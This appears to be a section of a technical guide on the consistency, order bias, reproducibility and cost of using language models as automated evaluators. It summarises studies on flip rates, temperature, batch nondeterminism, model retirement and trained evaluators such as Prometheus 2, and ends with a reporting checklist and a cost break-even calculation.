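| The wording of the prompt | The usual verdict | Share of usual verdicts that change |
| The rating scale | How the texts compare | Agreement between scores on the two scales |

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, defines the flip rate for a pair of texts as

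flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common verdict) / (all runs)

Suppose an evaluator compares two product descriptions ten times. It prefers A seven times, prefers B twice and declares a tie once. The flip rate is 1 − 7/10 = 30%. If the ten runs reflect the true probabilities, two single runs would disagree more often than that, 46% of the time, because they match with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54.

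For scores, many researchers use Krippendorff's alpha and treat each run as a separate rater. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A common threshold for good agreement is 0.8. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) proposed using McDonald's omega, which treats repeated judgments like the questions in a psychological test. Because studies use different measures, their figures are often hard to compare.

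### Why the same request can produce different verdicts

Most of the variation comes from sampling. At temperature 1, the software draws each token in proportion to its probability, so a judge that gives "A" 80% and "B" 20% has a flip rate of about 20%. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token. If the judge explains its reasoning first, the software samples the explanation too, and an early remark that one answer is wordy can influence the verdict.

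Temperature 0 removes the deliberate randomness, but small numerical differences can remain. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. With three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Providers process customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions inside the model. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes after that token may then differ.

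Yagubyan measured the effect of temperature with two small OpenAI models, which compared pairs of answers to 29 questions:

| Judge | Flip rate at temperature 1 | Flip rate at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

Yagubyan says the remaining flips are probably due to numerical differences. Answer order is another possible cause. The main experiment shuffled the order of the two answers from trial to trial, and the temperature-0 runs repeated that comparison, presumably with the same shuffling. A judge with no randomness that always chose the first answer would then have a flip rate of about 50%, which is what GPT-4.1-mini had on one question. The temperature-0 figures also look slightly lower because they come from 10 trials per question instead of 50. For a judge that chose between the two answers at random with equal probability, the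 flip-rate formula would give an average of 38% with 10 trials and 44% with 50.

Other studies confirm that prompted judges are fairly stable at temperature 0. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* ran 12 judges five times each with three prompts. The lowest agreement between runs was 95.5%, and small models such as Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters were at least as stable as GPT-4o. But not every model allows temperature 0. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, runs only at temperature 1.

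### Close calls cause most of the flips

The flip rate at temperature 1 averaged about 14% but varied widely between questions. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 trials on 8 of the 29 questions, and its median flip rate was 4%. On another 8 questions, the flip rate exceeded 20%. GPT-4.1-mini had the highest rate, 56%, on a reasoning question. A rate above 50% is possible because a tie is a third option, so the most common verdict can appear in fewer than half the trials.

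Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers, which the judges scored 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average. A judge should flip less often when one answer is clearly better, so the 14% flip rate is a poor guide to how often a judge would flip on texts that differ widely in quality.

The difficulty of the task also affected Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*. They ran three open-weight models three times each with sampling switched on, and calculated Krippendorff's alpha across the runs:

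| Judge | Is the summary factually consistent? | Which chatbot did better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3 (32 billion) | 0.788 | 0.563 |

None of the judges reached 0.8. On the MT-Bench chatbot comparisons, even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. A single sampled verdict from these models is weak evidence about any one pair.

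### Swapping the two texts

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran the largest test of order effects in prompted judges, reported in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 general-purpose models, none of them fine-tuned evaluators, from nine providers on three benchmarks: MT-Bench, which has human preferences between chatbot answers; JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct; and RewardBench. They collected about 541,000 judgments, all at temperature 0, and switched off or limited the models' long reasoning where they could.

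For 17 of the models, they repeated each comparison three to five times and also swapped the answers. Five of the 17 show how much the judges differed:

| Judge | Alpha across repeated runs, MT-Bench | Verdict changed after swap, MT-Bench | Verdict changed after swap, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
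| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| *Average of all 17* | 0.944 | 9.9% | 17.3% |

On MT-Bench, Qwen3 was the most stable of the 17 judges across repeated runs on the same input, and the least stable when the order of the answers was swapped. In the extreme, a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict on every repeated run but change its preference on every swap. Repeated runs in a single order therefore can't detect sensitivity to answer order.

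*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduced SAGE, a test of LLM judges that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders, giving 30 verdicts. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the judge must distinguish answers of similar quality.

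The first measure is the share of pairs where the judge gives a different verdict on the same two answers after their order is swapped. Among 13 prompted models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 7.2% on the easy version and 25.0% on the hard one. Llama 3.1 8B had 22.1% and 57.3%. A judge that chose between the two answers at random would score 50%, so a figure well above that means the order of the answers affects the verdict more than their content does. The models ran at their default temperatures, so some of the changes are sampling noise.

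SAGE's second measure is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, no ranking fits. On the hard version, an average of 4.08 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 30 verdicts per question would have to change. The two orders conflicted on an average of 3.75 of the 15 pairs per question (25.0%), and each conflict requires at least one change. Almost all of the contradictions therefore came from order effects and noise rather than circular preferences.

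The paper also reports a test of 20 graduate students, whose verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. It presents this as evidence against treating human labels as a gold standard. However, different students judged the two orders, so the figures show how often people disagree with one another rather than how often a person would change their own verdict.

### Rewording the prompt and changing the scale

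Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning as the first and tried both on ten questions. The most common verdict over 20 trials changed in 5 of 20 combinations of judge and question. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a judge whose verdicts are almost evenly split can favor a different one when the trials are repeated with the same prompt.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a coefficient to measure how much results vary between differently worded versions of a prompt, and counts 0.10 or less as consistent. On SummEval's news summaries, only 11 of 28 combinations of model and criterion met that standard, although most stayed below 0.20. Larger models tended to be less sensitive to wording on text tasks.

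Letting the criteria vary from pair to pair causes some of the instability. In another SAGE experiment, the judge wrote a rubric once for each question and used it for all 15 pairs. This reduced order instability by 16.1% and the number of contradictory verdicts by 11.0%. A user who supplies a fixed rubric should get some of the same benefit.

*Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (Lee, Hong and Thorne, 2024) is an early study of rating scales. GPT-3.5 and four open models of 7 billion parameters scored texts for harmlessness, helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. Each model used four scales (1 to 5, 1 to 10, "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and yes or no), with no definition of the criterion, a short one or a long one.

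Longer definitions tended to make repeated scores more consistent, though the pattern was uneven. For all models except Mistral's, verbal and yes-or-no answers were less consistent across runs than numerical scores. Scores from 1 to 5 matched scores from 1 to 10 fairly well, but matched the verbal scale less well. Yes-or-no verdicts matched the ten-point scores poorly for every model. A team that changes its scale halfway through a project therefore can't simply convert its old scores to the new one.

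Judgements change even more when a judge switches from scoring answers to comparing them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* checked how often a judge's separate scores for two answers implied the same result as its direct comparison of them. For GPT-5-Chat the two agreed on 77.7% of easy pairs and 41.5% of hard ones, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 68.5% and 32.5%. Yagubyan found a likely reason, which is that a judge forced to choose can pick a winner even when the difference is negligible. The judges usually had a favourite when they compared two answers, even though the average scores they gave those answers differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points out of 10.

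### Are trained evaluators more consistent?

Few researchers have run a fine-tuned evaluator repeatedly on the same texts. One of the rare tests is in an appendix to *Prometheus 2*, where Kim and colleagues had each evaluator score the same answers three times at temperature 1. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha:

| Evaluator | Vicuna Bench | MT Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 13B, prompted | 0.202 | 0.300 | 0.404 |
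| Prometheus 13B, trained from it | 0.573 | 0.518 | 0.562 |
| Mistral 7B, prompted | 0.516 | 0.439 | 0.588 |
| Prometheus 2 7B, trained from it | 0.602 | 0.534 | 0.599 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, prompted | 0.546 | 0.623 | 0.698 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B, trained from it | 0.638 | 0.686 | 0.787 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 0.737 | 0.827 | 0.836 |
| Claude 3 Opus, prompted | 0.828 | 0.860 | 0.898 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that training improves consistency only slightly and that size matters more. The results for Prometheus 2 fit this conclusion, with gains between 0.01 and 0.10. The first Prometheus gained much more, between 0.16 and 0.37, because its base model, Llama 2 Chat, was so inconsistent. The two large commercial models, which did not have this training, were more consistent than any trained evaluator in every column.

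Training did more to prevent contradictory rankings, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Mistral 7B avoided these contradictions in 87.1% of cases, and the evaluator trained from it avoided them in 97.6%, slightly above GPT-4 Turbo's 95.7%. But this test used the same kind of material as the training data.

Prometheus 2 was also more consistent than GPT-4 Turbo between scoring and comparing. On three sets of human preferences, the 7-billion-parameter version was 0.5 to 7.5 points less accurate when it scored the answers separately than when it compared them directly. GPT-4 Turbo lost 7.2 to 28.9 points, though it had more room to drop because it was more accurate at direct comparison on all three sets.

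SAGE provides a second comparison between trained evaluators and their base models. These are the shares of hard pairs where swapping the answers changed the result:

| Base model | Prompted base | Trained evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68.7% | M-Prometheus 49.0%; JudgeLRM 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.5% | M-Prometheus 52.8%; JudgeLRM 64.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 76.5% | Prometheus 2 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | Skywork Critic 44.0% |

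Five of the six trained evaluators were more stable than their base models, often by a wide margin. The exception was the smaller JudgeLRM, which *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* attributes to biases in its training data. But even the best trained evaluator had an instability rate of 44.0%, not far from chance, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, which wasn't trained for judging, had 38.8%. On this evidence, a team with an old small model could make it more stable by training it, but would gain at least as much stability by switching to a newer general model of similar size.

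Decision models, the trained evaluators that return only probabilities, are much more consistent. Rao and Callison-Burch sent Perplexity's Decider the same requests about 106 texts twice within minutes, and every verdict and probability was identical. They didn't test it over several days, and Perplexity warns that answers occasionally differ.

TypeSafe's Jev was slightly less stable. Rao and Callison-Burch ran it five times on a set of chemistry answers, and about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once. All of those verdicts had an average probability within 0.1 of 0.5, so a team could identify the unstable ones from a single run. The probabilities changed more often. Only 4% to 36% of them were identical in all five runs, depending on how the question was asked.

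The prompted GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same score twice on 71 of 82 judgments, or 87%. With so few judgments, the true rate could plausibly be from 78% to 92%. The comparison with Jev is also uneven, because Jev's judgments were yes-or-no, while Luna's were mostly on scales with several levels, where there are more ways to disagree.

The gap between Luna and the decision models probably comes more from random sampling than from training. Luna samples an explanation and a verdict at temperature 1, whereas a decision model calculates the probability of each answer and picks the highest. A team could do the same with an open-weight model without fine-tuning it, and should see similar stability.

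### Stable scores can still be wrong

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, compared two small open-weight models with human graders. A very small language model, GPT-2, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored every answer from 0 to 100, and each judge scored it three times using a rubric:

| | Llama 3 (8 billion) | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
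| Pearson correlation with human scores | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average difference from human scores | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

Llama was more consistent than the other judge but less accurate. The human graders' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so disagreement among them can't explain this. Llama's accuracy also depended heavily on the subject. Its scores had a correlation of 0.592 with the human scores on factual questions and only 0.026 on maths. Neither judge was trained for evaluation, and GPT-2's answers are far weaker than those most teams need to grade, so the exact figures may not apply to other uses.

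Norman and colleagues also found that a stable judge can be inaccurate. Qwen3, their most stable judge across runs, had a kappa of only 0.289 on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.875. The judges' ranking depended on the benchmark, with Llama 3.3 placing 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench.

Norman and colleagues' best-known finding is that simple agreement figures overstate how well the judges match human preferences. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, which it estimates at about one third, but correcting 85% for that gives a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, since the simple figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie and kappa apparently includes them.

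### What averaging can and cannot fix

Running the evaluator several times and averaging the scores reduces random error. If single scores have a standard deviation of σ and the runs are independent, the average of n runs has a standard error of σ/√n. Yagubyan measured a spread of about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale at temperature 1. Suppose the evaluator also has a bias of −0.4, so that it gives a text that deserves a 7.0 an average of 6.6:

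| Runs averaged | Random error | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.4 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.30 | −0.4 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.20 | −0.4 | 0.45 |
| 36 | 0.10 | −0.4 | 0.41 |

The last column is the square root of the squared random error plus the squared bias. Averaging nine runs cuts the random error from 0.6 to 0.2 but doesn't change the bias, so another 27 runs barely reduce the total error. The average also looks more trustworthy than it is. After nine runs, it will usually fall between 6.2 and 7.0, and nothing in the scores shows that the centre of that range is too low.

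Measured gains from averaging are real but modest. When Lee and colleagues averaged five scores instead of using one, the correlation with GPT-4's scores rose in 19 of 20 combinations of model and criterion, from 0.38 to 0.44 on average. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared three options for checking the factual consistency of summaries. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries:

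| Judge | One sampled run | Majority of three | Sampling switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

A majority vote added 1.2 to 2.5 points. Switching off sampling (temperature 0) made the verdicts repeatable but no more accurate. The differences from a single sampled run are under one point and mostly within the normal variation between runs, although Haldar and Hockenmaier say that switching off sampling harms accuracy. It also makes averaging almost pointless, because the runs are nearly identical.

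The number of votes needed depends on how often the judge changes its verdict. In Yagubyan's data, one trial matched the majority of 50 trials 86.6% of the time. Taking the majority of three trials raised this to about 90%, and eleven raised it to 95%. For the 15 questions with the highest flip rates, reaching 90% took 15 trials, and 50 weren't enough to reach 95%. These figures measure agreement with the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. If a judge picks the wrong answer 70% of the time on some pair, the majority of nine independent runs will be wrong 90% of the time.

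Averaging repeated runs can remove position bias if the runs cover both orders equally. A preference for the first answer helps A in one order and B in the other, so the two effects roughly cancel out. Adding more runs does not remove a preference for long answers, because it favours the same text in both orders.

A team that needs only an average over many texts may not need repeated runs. With 100 texts scored once each, a random error of 0.6 per text shrinks to 0.06 for the average. The bias of −0.4 would remain, and the team would need human scores for some of the texts to find it.

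## Can another team repeat the evaluation later?

Suppose a team uses one evaluator to score ten chatbots and publishes the ranking. A year later, another team wants to add an eleventh chatbot. Its score is comparable with the old ones only if the second team can run the same evaluator in the same way, which means keeping six things fixed:

| What has to stay the same | Evaluator run from stored weights | Evaluator used through a commercial interface |
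|---|---|---|
| Model | The team keeps the file | The provider decides what a name refers to and how long it works |
| Prompt and rubric | The team decides | The team decides |
| Decoding settings, such as temperature | The team decides | The team can change only what the provider allows |
| Order of texts and criteria | The team decides | The team decides |
| Parser | The team decides | The team decides |
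| Serving software and hardware | The team decides | The provider decides |

An evaluation is also harder to repeat if the team doesn't publish the parts it fully controls. The parser, the small program that extracts the verdict from the model's reply, is easy to overlook. In the tests for *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes left out a closing bracket, and the researchers made their parser more tolerant to keep the model in the study. Some other models answered "somewhat similar" when the prompt allowed only "similar" or "not similar". A stricter parser would have extracted fewer verdicts from the same replies.

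### Models that change or disappear

A model's name doesn't always identify one fixed model. OpenAI, for example, lists both "gpt-5" and the dated "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and a provider can point an undated name at a newer version. The names of Anthropic's latest models, such as "claude-fable-5-2", contain no date. Such a name may still refer to a fixed model, but users have to rely on the provider to say so.

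Google said on 1 December 2026 that it would introduce "automatic routing" for its Gemini 2.5 models as part of their retirement, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a feed that collects companies' announcements. If that means newer models will answer requests sent to the old names, an evaluation script would keep running but return scores from a different judge, which is more convenient than an error message but less safe.

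Retirement is the more common problem. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page promises at least 60 days' notice for public models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, though its notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 came only three months before their shutdown date. These schedules affect many of the experiments on prompted judges:

| Judge | Used by | End of standard access |
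|---|---|---|
| Claude v1.3 | Lin and Chen | 6 November 2024 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Kim and colleagues | 5 January 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Mittal and colleagues | 15 June 2026 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | Mittal and colleagues | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini | Yagubyan | 14 January 2027 |

There are exceptions to the official shutdown dates. Amazon's cloud service sets its own dates for Anthropic's models, and OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Access can also end early for some users. A complaint on Google's developer forum, *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, describes new users being denied access before the model's official end date. In that case, the original team can still rerun its evaluation, but a second team can't.

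In *CARE-MH*, Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026) tried to repeat three benchmarks for mental health chatbots. For one of them, MentalBench, the original judge, GPT-4o, was still available, and its new scores were nearly identical to the published ones. For another, MentalChat16K, both original judges were no longer available. The replacements, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave lower scores on almost every quality, especially empathy and active listening.

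The paper says that the old and new judges scored identical answers, but it also reports that 6 of 2,000 answers failed to generate. This suggests that the researchers regenerated the answers, so some of the drop may come from different answers rather than the change of judge.

Rankings were more robust than scores. When judges from four model families rated empathy on the third benchmark, they consistently put Gemini 2.5 Pro first and human counsellors last. A team can often change judges if it needs only a rough ranking, but not if it is comparing this year's average score with last year's.

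### Settings that users can't change

For one benchmark, Sprigler and colleagues ran the judges at the original temperature of 0, except for GPT-5, which required temperature 1. Some newer judges also used so many tokens on hidden reasoning that their answers came back incomplete or empty, so the researchers had to raise the token limit.

Version 2026-10-21 of Anthropic's interface removed the temperature setting and two other sampling controls for every model, and it now returns an error if a user includes them. Earlier versions already rejected non-default values for Claude 4.7 and later models. A team can't move a judging script written for temperature 0 to these models unchanged.

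### An audit of twelve essay graders

Replacing one judge with another shifts scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) measures the shift more precisely than *CARE-MH* does. The audit tested 12 language models for the faults that human examiners are known to have. Sunkavalli pre-registered it, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

The audit used two collections of student essays. The main one had 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, with human scores from 0 to 200 on each of five skills. The other had 1,400 English essays from a 2012 competition called ASAP, each scored by two trained raters. The judges were general models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, all prompted through Amazon's cloud service. Each scored every essay three times at temperature 0.7. The study took 110,571 requests and cost about $460.

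**Severity** is how far a judge's average score lies from the human average. On ENEM's 1,000-point scale, the judges ranged from 30 points above the human average (Llama 3.3) to 189 points below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so judges with similar correlations can differ by 219 points on average for the same essays. On the English essays, the two trained raters' averages differed by about 1% of the score range, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

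Sunkavalli measured **halo** as the correlation between sub-scores that remained after a statistical model had accounted for the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of each skill. In the planned comparison, halo averaged 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for the human raters, but the judges had scored Portuguese essays and the humans English ones. When the judges scored the same traits of the same English essays as the humans, they showed less halo than the humans. On one set of essays, the median judge had a halo of 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two humans. On the other, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59.

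Sunkavalli considers the question open because the second comparison was not part of the original plan. Scoring each skill in a separate request roughly halved the median halo among the six cheapest judges, from 0.31 to 0.16. That supports the argument for separate requests, although evidence from other studies suggests they don't make scores more accurate.

The audit's most important result for reproducibility concerns new versions. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the ENEM essays:

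| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance could plausibly explain. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two year groups would have seen marks fall by 133 points for equally good writing. The changes also had no consistent direction. Sonnet's marks rose with one update and fell sharply with the next, so a team can't use one change to predict another.

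Sunkavalli had expected "silent drift", in which severity changes but agreement with human scores stays the same. Instead, agreement, measured by weighted kappa, clearly changed in four of the five pairs. A team that regularly checks agreement would therefore notice most of these updates, but it wouldn't learn how many points to add or subtract.

One of the study's judges, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable to accounts like Sunkavalli's after scoring the Portuguese essays but before scoring the English ones. Sunkavalli noticed at the next scheduled check, which required every judge to rescore the same 12 essays at temperature 0.

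The comparisons are limited because they all come from one cloud service and each combines the effect of new weights with that of any change in the software that runs them. Paraphrasing the rubric changed the judges' order from harshest to most lenient only slightly in Portuguese (a Kendall correlation of 0.89) but considerably in English (0.56). A second team that paraphrases the rubric may therefore get different results even with the same models.

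### Catching and correcting a version change

A team can detect most of these changes by scoring a fixed set of essays with both versions and testing whether the average difference is zero. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change in Opus took about 100. If the change per essay has a standard deviation of 50 points, the average over 20 essays has a standard error of 50/√20 ≈ 11 points, so a 19-point change is hard to tell from noise. With 100 essays, the standard error is 5 points. The team should save the old version's scores in advance, since that version may not be available later.

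If the fixed essays also have human scores, the team can correct each version's average separately. With 100 such essays, this removed the false 133-point drop almost entirely, leaving a typical error of about 7 points. But correcting the average doesn't make the new judge score each essay as the old one did. Across all the judges, it reduced the typical error on a single essay only from 191 to 160 points, because the judges also ranked the essays differently from the human scores.

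### Why the same weights can give different outputs

Sunkavalli also tested how much of the variation between repeated runs came from random sampling, by comparing the runs at temperature 0.7 with runs at 0, which switches random sampling off. If the variance of a judge's repeated scores falls from 1,000 to 400, for example, sampling accounts for 60% of it. Across 11 judges, the share ranged from 38%, where most of the variation remained at temperature 0, to 100%, where the judge gave identical scores every time.

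That remaining variation probably comes from the small rounding differences that temperature 0 doesn't remove. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that these differences arise mostly because the server processes requests in batches, which change with the number of other people using it. Given exactly the same batch, the software that runs a language model normally produces exactly the same numbers. Many engineers had blamed the parallel cores of graphics processors (GPUs), which may finish in a different order each time, but the paper shows that this explanation is mostly wrong.

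The software divides long sums differently for small and large batches to keep all the processor's cores busy. Each core can handle a whole sum for one request when the batch is large, but several cores might share one sum when it is small and combine their partial results at the end. Each method is repeatable, but the two methods can round differently.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

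A judge has hundreds of chances to diverge like this if it writes a long explanation before its verdict, compared with one if it returns only the verdict.

The solution is to make the calculations "batch-invariant", so that the software divides each sum the same way however many requests it is processing. For example, it might always cut a sum of 1,000 terms into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, instead of choosing their size according to how many cores are free. With this change, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

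Two widely used open-source programs for running language models now offer this option:

- **SGLang** added it in September 2025. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. In one test, 50 trials of the same prompt under different conditions produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in the new mode. Users can also set a seed for each request, which makes the random draws repeatable at temperatures above 0.
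- **vLLM** has a similar mode that users switch on with a single setting. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page still describes it as a beta feature. It lists the hardware and models that work, including versions of Qwen3, Llama 3, DeepSeek and OpenAI's open-weight models.

Neither a criteria prompt nor a fine-tuned evaluator guarantees the same output on a different type of GPU or software version. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model varied by up to 9% at temperature 0, depending on the type and number of GPUs and the batch size. That model was answering questions, but a model that reasons at length before scoring a text could be just as sensitive.

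These effects matter most when someone disputes an individual verdict. For an average over many texts, a version change is usually the bigger problem because it can shift all the scores in the same direction.

### Stored weights make the difference

Reproducibility depends on access to the weights, whether or not anyone has trained the model to judge:

| | Anyone can store the weights | Only the provider has the weights |
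|---|---|---|
| **Prompted general model** | Qwen3, Llama 3.3 | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| **Trained evaluator** | Prometheus 2, Decider | Jev, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 |

OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with the models they are based on, so an evaluator fine-tuned from GPT-4.1 will stop working on 14 January 2027. The team that owns it can't easily train a replacement at OpenAI, because the company has closed self-service fine-tuning to new customers and, from 6 January 2027, existing customers won't be able to start new training jobs. The team can use its training data to fine-tune an open-weight model, but that would produce a different evaluator.

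A prompted open-weight model, by contrast, is as reproducible as Prometheus 2 and may be more accurate. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* compared the 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus 2 with Qwen2.5, a general model of the same size, on eight small datasets covering tasks such as spotting harmful advice, personal information and factual errors. Prompted Qwen2.5 did better on average, and Prometheus 2 was ahead only on personal information.

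The comparison was somewhat unfair to Prometheus 2. The researchers used it for yes-or-no verdicts, which it had not been trained to give, and it may have performed worse without reference answers. Still, a team can keep an evaluator for later use without training one.

Open weights help only if the team records exactly which file it used. Sprigler and colleagues ran what appeared to be the same three open-weight models whose answers one of the benchmarks had scored, but some average scores differed from the published ones by more than a point on a five-point scale. The original researchers did not reply when asked where they had obtained the models. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, would have shown whether the files matched.

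Whether another team can repeat an evaluation also depends on how the first team accessed the model. Three of the judges in Sunkavalli's audit were open-weight models accessed through Amazon's service. Another team could download the weights but not Amazon's software or settings. The service might, for instance, store the parameters with fewer digits to save memory, which can change the scores.

### A frozen evaluator keeps its mistakes

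A stored evaluator will make the same mistakes in five years that it makes today. If it gives strong essays too little credit, strong writers in every future group will lose marks. Sunkavalli found that, relative to human raters, all 11 judges were harsher on the better essays in some sets of English essays, though one set showed the reverse.

An evaluator can become less accurate even if its weights stay the same, because judges tend to be less accurate on texts from newer and stronger models. A team that keeps the same evaluator also misses out on better ones. A commercial provider's update may be an improvement, even if it prevents direct comparison of old and new scores.

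Freezing an evaluator is still useful because people can then investigate its errors. If a stored evaluator turns out to be biased against informal writing, the team can measure the bias, correct the old scores or score the texts again. If the evaluator has been retired, the team can only work with the replies it saved.

A sensible compromise is to introduce a better evaluator while keeping the old one as a reference. The team can score the same texts with both for a while, compare each with fresh human labels, and report how much of any change in scores comes from the new evaluator.

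### What to report

The following checklist works for both prompted and trained evaluators:

1. **Model:** the full name and version. For open weights, add the download source and a checksum. For a trained evaluator, add the base model and the training data.
2. **Access:** the provider or platform, the dates of the run and any announced retirement date.
3. **Prompt:** the complete text, including the rubric, any worked examples or reference answers, and whether each request covered one criterion or several.
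4. **Settings:** temperature, other sampling controls, seed, token limit and reasoning level, with a note of any that the provider fixed.
5. **Order and repeats:** how the team ordered the texts and criteria, how many times it ran each judgment and how it combined the results.
6. **Parser:** the code, the rule for invalid answers and the number of replies it affected. In Sunkavalli's audit, scores had to be multiples of 40, so a judge's 100 could have become 80 or 120. The rule was to round down.
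7. **Software and hardware:** the serving program and its version, the number format of the weights, the type and number of GPUs, and whether batch-invariant mode was on.
8. **Raw replies:** every request and response, so that others can check the parsing and statistics even after the model has gone.
9. **Fixed texts:** 20 to 100 texts with the evaluator's scores and, if possible, human scores, for testing any replacement.

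## What each strategy costs

A criteria prompt costs little to set up, but the team pays for every text it scores. Fine-tuning an evaluator costs more at the start but usually makes each text cheaper to score. Which strategy costs less overall depends mainly on how many texts the team scores.

### The break-even point

Providers of commercial models charge by the token. They set one price for input (the tokens in the request) and a higher one for output (the tokens the model writes). Scoring one text with a prompted model therefore costs

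cost per text = requests × runs × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Here "requests" is the number needed to cover all the criteria once, and "runs" is the number of times the team repeats each judgment. With a trained evaluator, the team pays a fixed sum for data, training and validation, plus the computing cost of each text. The number of texts at which the two strategies cost the same is

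break-even = fixed cost / (prompting cost per text − trained evaluator's cost per text)

The figures in this example are illustrative. A team scores each text once on four criteria, using a model that costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Scoring each criterion in a separate request takes 1,500 input tokens and 150 output tokens per request, while scoring all four in one request takes 2,000 and 600. A trained evaluator would instead have a fixed cost of $2,000 and a running cost of $0.0005 per text.

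| | Four separate requests | One joint request |
|---|---|---|
| Input per text | $0.006 | $0.002 |
| Output per text | $0.003 | $0.003 |
| Total per text | $0.009 | $0.005 |
| Saving per text with the trained evaluator | $0.0085 | $0.0045 |
| Break-even | about 235,000 texts | about 444,000 texts |

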